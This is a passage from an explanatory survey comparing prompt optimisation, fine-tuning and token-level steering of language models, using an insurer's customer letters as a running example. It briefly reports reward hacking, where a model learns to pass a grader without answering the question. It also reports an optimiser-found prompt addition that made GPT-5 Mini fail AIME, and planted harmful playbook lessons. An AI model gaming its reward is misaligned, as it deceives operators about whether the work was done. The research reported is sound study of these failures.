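where $n$ is the number of validation cases, $k$ is the number of prompts tried, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the score difference between the new prompt and the old. For GEPA's HotpotQA run on DeepSeek, $n$ was 100, $k$ was 9 and $\sigma$ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. The winning prompt led by only 1.3 points in validation and was slightly worse than the original on new questions. On MATH-500 the lead was 6.0 points, against an expected 3.4 from luck, and the improvement carried over. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because successive prompts resemble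 one another, but it shows why a lead of a few points on 50 or 100 letters shouldn't persuade the insurer of much. It needs a third set of letters that the optimiser has never seen.

Results also vary from one run to the next. *MAGE* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of GEPA's accuracy across random seeds was about 7 points in an experiment with 50 test questions, and 2.4 points on a set of hard logic problems. GEPA also has an optional step that merges the best parts of two prompts. In the original experiments, this step helped GPT-4.1 mini and hurt Qwen3 8B. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that merging could help both models with the right settings, but that features of the prompts didn't predict which merges GEPA would accept.

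Prompt optimisers often make prompts longer. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Five of the added lessons applied to particular benchmark tasks and included exact file paths and error messages, which would be of little use on unfamiliar tasks. *ESPO* (2026), which proposes a competing optimiser, describes GEPA adding marginal rules to an already good prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without changing its accuracy. Longer prompts can still perform better. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA made the hand-written instructions for a model that reviews tool calls about 4.5 times as long, and two accuracy scores rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points.

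Evidence on moving a prompt to another model is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, where they raised the score by 9 points. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt did best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used to develop it, but hand-written prompts beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both algebra and graduate-level science. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests a very small test where one answer is worth almost 3 points. Even so, a customer whose provider retires models every few months should expect to rerun the tests, and perhaps the optimiser, each time.

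Sometimes the steps around the model need to change rather than the prompt's wording. *FAPO* (2026) describes an optimiser that edits prompts first but may also alter those steps. It did so on HoVer and IFBench after concluding that prompt edits were not enough. For HoVer, it increased the rounds of search from three to four or five. The altered systems gained 25 to 49 points on HoVer and 20 to 39 on IFBench, depending on the model.

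### Lessons that accumulate

While GEPA produces a finished set of instructions, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) builds a growing "playbook" of short lessons. Zhang and colleagues designed it after seeing that notes can lose most of their content when a model repeatedly rewrites them. In one AppWorld run with an earlier method, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens and the agent was scoring 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and the agent's score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

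ACE avoids this by never asking a model to rewrite the whole playbook. It divides the work into three roles, which the same model can fill. The Generator attempts a task and marks which lessons helped or misled it. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts new lessons, and the Curator turns them into short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the playbook, updates the counts of how often each entry helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates. One of the insurer's entries might read: "A refund request that follows a rejected claim is a complaint."

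The table gives average scores in per cent. The Reflector had access to the correct answers in some ACE runs, and in others only to what the agent could observe, such as whether its code ran.

| Test and model | No adaptation | GEPA | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| AppWorld (normal tasks only), GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
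| Finance, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Finance, GPT-5.1 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 77.4 |

Adding entries one at a time accounts for much of the benefit. On AppWorld's normal tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 53.3% without ACE, 56.9% with a version without the incremental updates, and 70.3% with the full method. The playbook makes every request longer. On AppWorld, the agent processed more than twice as many input tokens as with GEPA's prompt, though prompt caching can offset much of the added cost.

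ACE needs trustworthy feedback. An AppWorld agent can see when its code fails, so it learns almost as much without the correct answers. Labelling terms in financial documents gives no such signal, and an ACE agent that learned during that task without correct answers scored 67.3%, compared with 70.7% with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues also planted harmful lessons. One bad update in every five steps did little damage, but one at every step lowered the score below the starting point.

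A playbook can also grow so long that it hurts performance. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an ACE agent on the same labelling task for 1,000 steps, with a Curator that could only add entries. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps, then fell to 6.85%, by which time the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. By the end, 72% of outputs contained no final answer that the scoring program could extract. Zhang and colleagues' design includes merging and pruning, so only a stripped-down version failed here, but the result shows that those steps are essential.

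*SpecForge* (2026) found a different problem when coding agents used ACE to write descriptions of how pieces of software behave. The playbook grew entry by entry, but the agent rewrote all its descriptions from the latest playbook every round. One round spoiled two descriptions that had been fully correct, and the agent took the next two rounds to recover. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) improves the procedure that builds the context as well as the context itself. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trials.

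### When a model doesn't do what the prompt says

Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as spacing and separators, and the accuracy of the open-weight model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points. Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompt optimiser GEPA in reverse to find harmless-seeming additions that would make a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, fail. The prompt they found mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. This is a worst case because an optimiser searched for the prompt, but an insurer's prompt may also combine irrelevant details with a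 strict layout.

Wording can also bias a model's judgments without lowering its overall accuracy. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small open-weight models the same pairs of sentences and varied whether the prompt emphasised agreement, contradiction or uncertainty. The emphasis measurably changed the models' answers. A model told to watch for complaints may therefore report them in letters that contain none, and the insurer would miss these errors if it checked only the overall score.

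Zaib and Alhazmi note that when a prompt sets formality, sentiment and persona at once, the output tends to favour one at the expense of the others. Models also sometimes fail to follow narrow rules that a program can check. On IFBench, whose constraints include using a word a minimum number of times, GPT-4.1 mini scored 47.8% with the original prompt and 56.0% with the best prompt GEPA found.

Models can also perform worse when they receive instructions piece by piece. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into parts and revealed them over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models often committed to an answer before they had all the information and then failed to recover. The test used models from 2025 and earlier, so the size of the drop may be out of date. Restating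 all the requirements in a fresh request is still an easy precaution.

The 2026 models follow instructions better, which makes faulty instructions more of a problem. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors but is more sensitive to everything in its context. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file can make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking all the files the model can read, and suggests stating in the prompt that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's. OpenAI gives no figures to support its account. Giummarra and colleagues offer some independent evidence that newer models need fewer explicit instructions. With only a one-line prompt, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash already did well at things developers used to spell out, such as keeping answers short and breaking a question into steps.

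Some behaviour is hard to put into words. In the *SpecForge* experiment, one playbook entry told the agent to explain how key parameters influence a method's behaviour. The advice was sound, but the entry stopped being marked "helpful" early on because the agent still had to discover what each parameter did. Mathematics may pose a similar problem, because advice to reason correctly isn't much help, whereas advice about where to search is easy to state and follow. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* used reinforcement learning to train a guide model to write prompts for an agent. The prompts raised the agent's answer score on HotpotQA by 11 points but did little for direct mathematical reasoning.

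### What a prompt can do in theory

Mathematical results on prompting seem at first to conflict. One shows that a prompt can affect a model only in a strictly limited way, while others show that the right prompt can make a fixed model compute almost anything.

The limit comes from Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* Language models are built from layers, and each layer has an attention step in which every token draws on the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. Petrov and colleagues studied prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors, instead of words, in front of the text at every layer. This is more flexible than a typed prompt, so its limits apply to typed prompts too. For a prefix of one vector, the output of the attention step at a given token becomes

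$$t' = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)t$$

where $t$ is the output without the prefix, $v$ is the prefix's fixed contribution, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. Suppose a token had divided its attention 60 to 40 between "late" and "train". If the prefix takes half, the shares become 30 and 20. The prefix has added something of its own, but "late" still gets one and a half times as much attention as "train". Fine-tuning can change that ratio. A prefix in the same layer cannot.

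Petrov and colleagues showed the effect with a small network trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning didn't. When they trained a network on several tasks, a prefix could select the one they wanted. They concluded that prompts are good at bringing out skills a model already has but may fail to teach a task that needs new patterns of attention. The limit is less strict for a deep network as a whole, because the prefix alters each layer's output, which can change the attention pattern in the next layer.

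The same three researchers later proved a result in the other direction. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a single attention step with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere if the prefix is long enough. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is one fixed transformer that can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right prompt and enough room to write out its intermediate steps.

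These theorems are consistent with the limit because they are about different models. They prove that some transformer with suitable weights exists, and they allow very long prefixes or outputs. In effect, the weights contain an interpreter and the prompt is the program. Petrov and colleagues' sorting network had only a procedure for sorting one way, with no interpreter that a prefix could program.

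Large commercial models are closer to the interpreter. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models Are Computationally Universal*, wrote a system prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply each of 2,027 simple text-replacement rules. Together, those rules can simulate any computer program if the model keeps writing for long enough. But even a modest calculation would take an enormous number of steps, and someone would still have to write the program, which nobody knows how to do for the insurer's house style.

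## What does fine-tuning do that a prompt cannot?

An insurer can fine-tune a model on a few hundred letters and the replies its best staff sent, instead of having to describe its house style. A prompt can hold examples too, but training on them can produce different results.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search among the behaviours that a fixed model can already produce, and fine-tuning as a change to which behaviours it can produce. This distinction is hard to apply because nobody can list everything a large model would do under the right prompt. Researchers have instead given both methods the same examples and compared the results. Which method works better depends on what the user wants to change, and sometimes on how much care went into the prompt or the training.

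### How a provider trains a model for a customer

On Google's cloud platform, the customer uploads a file of examples, chooses a base model and a few settings, such as the number of epochs (passes through the data), and starts a training job. The tuned model then runs at an endpoint in the customer's project, according to Google Cloud. The customer can send it requests but can't download it.

Such jobs usually train a LoRA adapter, which adds a correction to some of the model's matrices, the large tables that hold its weights:

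$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix with $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns. $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, where $r$, called the rank, is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical matrix width. A square matrix of that width has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original.

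With a rank of 8, every row of the correction $BA$ is a mixture of the same eight rows, so training can't adjust each weight independently. This limitation seems to matter little for most tasks. *LoRA* (2021) reports results as good as or better than those of full fine-tuning on four models, including the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. For GPT-3, the method could cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. Because $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, the provider can add it to $W$ before serving the model, so the adapter doesn't have to slow down the model's answers.

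Customers see little of how providers fine-tune closed models. Google Cloud let them choose an adapter size from 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI didn't say in its 2024 documentation whether its service used LoRA.

### What supervised and reinforcement training need from the user

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes as

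$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the answer the user supplied for it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. In the train example, the model gave "early" a probability of 0.24. If "early" is the desired word, the loss is 1.41, and raising the probability to 0.90 would cut it to about 0.11. The loss counts every token of the supplied answer, so the model picks up the greetings, length and mistakes of the staff's replies along with their substance.

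Reinforcement fine-tuning instead tries to maximise the average score of the model's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the user's reward function. For each prompt, Google's service samples several answers with their reasoning and scores each one between −1 and 1. In the simplest version of this method, the update is the same as in supervised training, except that the examples are the model's own answers and each counts in proportion to its score. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes, because if every sampled answer fails equally badly, the scores don't show which ones to favor.

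The quantities in the table come from Google Cloud.

| | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | Prompts and the answers wanted | Prompts, a reward function and any reference data it needs |
| Typical amount | Hundreds to thousands of examples | Dozens to a few hundred prompts |
| For the insurer | Letters and the replies staff sent | Letters and a program that checks replies |
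| Reasoning before the answer | Left out of training | Trained together with the answer |

Most of the work in reinforcement fine-tuning goes into the reward function. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to use the simplest grader that works, to prefer fixed checks over a model's judgment, and to start with 10 to 100 samples. It also warns of reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without doing the task. If the insurer's program checks only that a reply is short and quotes the claim number, training may produce replies that meet both conditions without answering the question.

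Microsoft and Google Cloud disagree about using reinforcement fine-tuning for tone. Microsoft says it is not a fit, while Google lists creative writing among the method's uses. Google assumes the user has a well-designed reward function, possibly with human or expert evaluation, and designing that function is the hard part. For tone, Google also offers preference tuning, where the user supplies pairs of replies and marks the better one in each pair.

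Supervised training has the side effect of teaching reasoning models to answer directly, because the examples contain answers but not the reasoning behind them. Google Cloud's guide for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 suggested turning thinking off or to its lowest level after supervised tuning, which could improve results on the tuned task and reduce costs. This suits sorting letters but is a poor choice for a disputed claim that takes several steps to work through, where reasoning may be the main benefit of paying for a strong model.

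### Drawing conclusions from new facts

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Clause 14 covers burst pipes". If a customer then asks which clause covers burst pipes, the model often can't answer, although a person who had learned the sentence could.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using invented facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have seen. They either fine-tuned the model on a collection of facts or put the collection in its prompt. For the largest collections, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents. They then checked which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

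One collection described fictional celebrities, such as a film director named Daphne Barrington. In training, the name came before the description. In the test, the model was given the description and had to pick the name from four options. It was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, although random guessing would have scored 25%.

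Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" makes the description more likely after the name, but does not directly make the name more likely after the description. When both are in the prompt, the model can look up either one as it answers. This difference partly explains the near-zero score. The test's design also contributed, because the training data included other celebrities whose names did follow their descriptions, and the tuned model learned to always answer with one of those names.

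In a test built from nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), the prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on reversals but much larger on syllogisms, where the model had to combine "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The richest collection contained 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with made-up names. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals there, probably because related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. The prompt still did better overall, but it helped very little when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

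Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They put the facts in a prompt, had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set nearly matched the prompt on the celebrities and beat it on several other tests. The insurer could do the same by adding "Burst pipes come under clause 14" to its file. This takes more computing before the model is deployed, and someone has to check the added conclusions, because the model will learn the wrong ones too.

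These experiments used one model family from 2024 and mostly nonsense words. Even within that family, prompting was not always better. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on syllogisms when the facts were in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning, which fits other evidence that small models use long prompts poorly.

### Storing facts in the weights

Customers may care more about whether the model remembers a fact at all than about what it can deduce. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether five closed models could learn new facts through OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. The facts came from September 2024 news, descriptions of invented people, altered medical guidelines and made-up names for functions in a programming library. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the OpenAI models, first on the training questions and then on questions that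 put the same facts another way.

| Facts and question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, training question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| Invented people, training question | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Medical guidelines, training question | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 |
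| Renamed functions, training question | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Renamed functions, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The paper reports averages on the altered questions of 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones, but these include two Gemini 1.5 models that failed to memorise most of the training questions. For the three OpenAI models alone, the averages are about 60% and 25%. Updating is harder because the old fact is still in the weights. A model trained on thousands of uses of a function's old name tends to keep using that name when writing code.

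Memorising also made some models overconfident. After learning that the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees, one model gave the same answer for 8 September 2030. None of the models improved much at comparing two of the invented people, such as saying which was heavier.

The way the researchers ran the training may explain part of the failure. They used the services' default settings except for the number of epochs, and small trials with other values brought no improvement. Three other layouts for the training data worked no better. But they didn't add the reversals and conclusions that later helped Lampinen and colleagues. The reworded news questions also used a new system prompt and layout, so a lower score may be partly because the model had tied the fact to its training prompt. The results come from a simple training job in 2024, and today's services may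 do better.

Later work suggests that a model can learn a fact and still not produce it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gave models different training in how to handle requests, then trained them identically on new facts. The models differed in their ability to retrieve those facts. In some cases, changing the context alone brought out a fact that had seemed missing. The insurer should therefore test each important fact with several kinds of question before concluding that training worked or failed.

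Even well-prepared training data hasn't made the prompt unnecessary. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) inserted 542 facts into models. Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic text and questions did no better than putting the facts in the prompt. The paper's own training method, SYNAPSE, did better on questions that required several facts or an understanding of causes, but it made errors with numbers until the researchers added retrieval. SYNAPSE with retrieval was the strongest method overall. Existing retrieval methods that searched a graph of facts did poorly, averaging 17% and declining to answer 73% of the time.

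Two other papers support this. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that combining an adapter trained on documents with the relevant text in the prompt worked better than using either alone. *SHINE* (2026) uses a separate network to turn a text into an adapter, without a training job for each document. For long texts, its adapter scored 32.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 55.9 with the text in the prompt. The paper suggests that limited training resources may explain the gap. For a price list that changes every quarter, retrieval is still simpler.

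### Keeping up a manner of speaking

A few examples in a prompt can set a model's tone surprisingly well, though fine-tuning may seem the natural way to do it. The evidence comes from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. API customers rarely see them. Comparing a base model with its finished version shows how much of an assistant's manner comes from later training.

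Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The two models' first choices matched at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining differences were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the opening words of a refusal. The researchers then wrote a prompt called URIAL, with rules and three example answers in the desired style. On their own test, base models with this prompt matched or beat some fully trained assistants.

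In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which each item has an opening request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Opening request: URIAL | Opening request: trained assistant | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: trained assistant |
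|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL kept up with fine-tuning on Llama 2, which Lin and colleagues had tested, but fell behind on most newer models. It did much worse on follow-up questions, partly because the three examples in its prompt all stop after a single answer. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the trained version's 7.73.

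The table's comparison is also unfair, because it sets three examples against the maker's entire training effort. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave prompting and supervised fine-tuning the same examples. On the opening request, the two methods scored almost the same for Mistral 7B until they had 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. On the follow-up, fine-tuning did better for both models, even though none of its training examples had a second turn.

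Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, perhaps because the examples were conveying a style, and a few good answers are enough for that. Mistral 7B scored 6.94 on the opening request when shown only the answers, and 6.99 when shown the questions too. Some of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and penalised repetition, and with those settings Mistral 7B scored 6.61 without any examples. When a study changes the prompt and the sampling settings together, it is easy to attribute the improvement to the wrong one.

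### Learning a task from the same examples

For task skill, the number of examples often decides which method wins. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) expresses this as a condition: fine-tuning on $n$ examples beats a prompt holding $N$ examples exactly when

$$L_B(n) < L_A(N)$$

where $L_B$ and $L_A$ are the expected losses of the tuned and the prompted model on a new case. The two curves can cross. A training file for Gemini 2.5 Flash could also hold 10 million text examples, far more than a prompt.

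In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) measured such curves on 23 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard test. They used Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models in three sizes and chose the training settings separately for each task. They also tried combining the two methods by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained examples and supplying examples again at the test. The scores are average percentages, and "150" stands for all the available training examples, which was 150 on most tasks.

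| Model size | Examples | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion weights | 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| 9 billion weights | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 9 billion weights | 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion weights | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 27 billion weights | 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

Prompting worked better than fine-tuning with 30 examples, but adding the rest did not improve it, and fine-tuning was ahead by the time there were 150. Combining the two worked best throughout. With 150 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far stronger model that was only prompted and scored 76.6%.

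The crossing point is less exact than it looks in the table. When Bornschein and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, the 9-billion-weight model reached 59.1% with 30 examples, slightly above prompting. When they used the same training settings for every task, the score for fine-tuning on 150 examples fell from 69.7% to 60.2%, and most of its lead over prompting disappeared. The combination of fine-tuning and prompting lost only one point. The prompts were also handicapped because they normally contained examples but no instructions. In a task where the researchers had flipped all the labels, adding a sentence that explained the flip improved both the tuned model and the combination.

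Examples in a prompt barely improved some skills. In one task, the model read 20 binary digits and had to write "Even" or "Odd" at each position, keeping a running count. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the sequences right with 100 examples in its prompt, and the largest Gemma 2 model got less than 2% right with 300. Fine-tuning the same Gemma model on about 100 examples raised its accuracy to 100%. Similarly, a prefix couldn't teach the sorting network to sort in descending order. But the prompts in the binary-digit task didn't state the rule in words, which might be all a current reasoning model needs.

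Training can also damage a skill the model already has. After either method that changed the weights, the model translated Bemba and Kurdish into English slightly worse than it did with prompting. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model already wrote English well and that training made its English a little less polished.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, April 2026) compares the two methods more strictly. The researchers taught 18 open-weight models made-up languages with exact grammars, giving each method the same strings (up to 1,024) and no instructions. They then tested whether the model gave correct strings a higher probability than slightly altered ones. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. On different languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new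 language was close to the old one. Results from prompting also varied much more between models and depended on which tokens made up the language.

This is compatible with the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, in which prompts did better than fine-tuning. In those experiments, models had to draw conclusions that the training text never stated, whereas with the made-up languages they had to produce more of the same pattern. Sorting letters is closer to the second kind of problem, as long as next year's letters resemble this year's.

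Ghosh and colleagues also explain why older studies disagree. Some that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for only one or a few epochs, whereas Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50. Some that favoured fine-tuning had compared models of different sizes or given the methods unequal numbers of examples. The wording of the training prompt can also matter. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) chose among paraphrases of the training prompt according to how well the model already handled them. Choosing the best paraphrase raised average performance on one series of tasks by roughly one to two points in most set-ups, and choosing the worst lowered it.

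### Specialist skill

With a prompting procedure called Medprompt, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers reported this in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), when many people expected specialist fields to need specially trained models. For each question, software found similar questions and gave them to GPT-4 as examples, together with reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. GPT-4 then answered several times, with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time, and its most common answer became the final one.

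That result is useful for choosing a product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, because Med-PaLM 2, the leading specialist, was a tuned Google model and GPT-4 came from OpenAI. A tuned GPT-4 with the same prompting procedure might have done better still.

A year later, a new model had overtaken both approaches. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, report these scores on MedQA:

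| Model and method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini, tuned on medical data, with web search | 91.1% |
| o1-preview, plain question | 96.0% |

OpenAI trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, which built part of what Medprompt did into the model's weights. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered its MedQA score, but taking a vote among several answers still helped. Memorised exam questions probably don't explain all of the gain, because o1-preview also scored 98.2% on a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. A firm planning specialist training should therefore consider how well the next general model might do without it.

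Fine-tuning still helps on narrower tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tuned models with 360 million to 3 billion weights to extract relationships from text, such as who is married to whom in a novel. The tuned models rivalled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the large models received the small models' prompt templates with a list of the permitted relationships and no examples. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) warns that comparisons with unoptimised prompts can mislead, so this one may well overstate the advantage of tuning. It does show that a small tuned model can match a large one whose prompt hasn't been optimised. Outsiders can't directly test the effect of tuning on the strongest closed models, because the providers don't let them tune those models.

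### Which changes favour the weights

A tuned model still needs a good prompt, and the best prompt may change during training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternated between GEPA, the prompt optimiser, and reinforcement learning, and reached 22.9% on a hard version of HoVer, the evidence-finding test. Optimising the prompt once and then training reached 18.7%, and giving the prompt optimisation a much larger budget didn't help. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) found that prompting and training each added less when the other was already good. A firm that compares fine-tuning with its first rough prompt will therefore overestimate the benefit of fine-tuning.

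Fine-tuning works better than prompting for a stable pattern that the firm can demonstrate many times but struggles to describe, such as its own categories for letters, an unusual layout or a manner that has to last through a long conversation. Google Cloud suggests considering fine-tuning from about 100 examples, which fits the range in which fine-tuning overtook prompting on BIG-Bench Hard. Prompting works better for facts, especially those that change or that the model must combine, and for tasks with only a few examples. It is also safer for skills the model already has, because training can weaken them.

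The best method is less clear for multi-step work that a program can score. Reinforcement fine-tuning suits such work in principle, but GEPA's prompts beat reinforcement learning on most of the tasks in the original comparison, and a newer model without fine-tuning may beat both. The insurer could compare all three on a few hundred of its own past claims, kept out of the prompt and the training data.

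## How can a small model steer a large one token by token?

A customer who can't train a closed model could, in principle, get the effect of training by changing the model's logits as it generates text. Calculating the exact change would take far too long, so researchers approximate it, usually with small models they can train. These approximations have worked well on open-weight models, but most need more access than the strongest closed models now offer.

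### What training with a reward aims for

Reinforcement fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Cohen and colleagues start from the best result that such training could reach:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of responding to the prompt $x$ with the complete answer $y$, $r$ is the reward for that answer, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability of every complete answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 increases by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0.

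Suppose a railway gives a reward of 1 to every answer that contains an apology. After "The train was", its model writes "late", "early" or "full" with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Assume it then apologises half the time after "late" and never after the other two words, so 33% of its answers contain an apology. Multiplying the probability of each answer with an apology by 7.4, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, raises that share to 79%.

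Software can reach the same 79% one token at a time by adding the ideal correction to each token's logit. This correction is the logarithm of the average $e^{r/\tau}$ over the token's possible continuations. After "late", $e^{r/\tau}$ is 7.4 for half the continuations and 1 for the other half, so the average is 4.2 and the correction is 1.43. For "early" and "full", the average is 1 and the correction is 0. The logits 2, 1 and 0 become 3.43, 1 and 0, which raises the probability of "late" from 0.67 to 0.89. At the next step, the same rule raises the probability of an apology after "late" from 0.5 to 0.88, so the two steps together produce an apology 79% of the time.

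The word "late" gets no reward itself, but it becomes more likely because it leads to apologies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two procedures always give the same distribution, so decoding can in principle match ideal training without changing any weights.

Averaging over continuations is difficult because the software would have to sample many of them for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, then start again at the next position.

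### Borrowing the correction from two small models

Proxy-tuning estimates the correction by comparing a small model before and after fine-tuning. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, explain why this makes sense. Any tuned model is the ideal result of training for some reward, and up to a scaling factor that reward is

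$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)}$$

where each $\pi$ is a model's probability of giving the answer $y$. The insurer therefore doesn't need to write a reward function for its house style. It can tune a small model on its old letters, and the change in that model's probabilities contains the reward.

Liu and colleagues apply this change to a larger model at every token:

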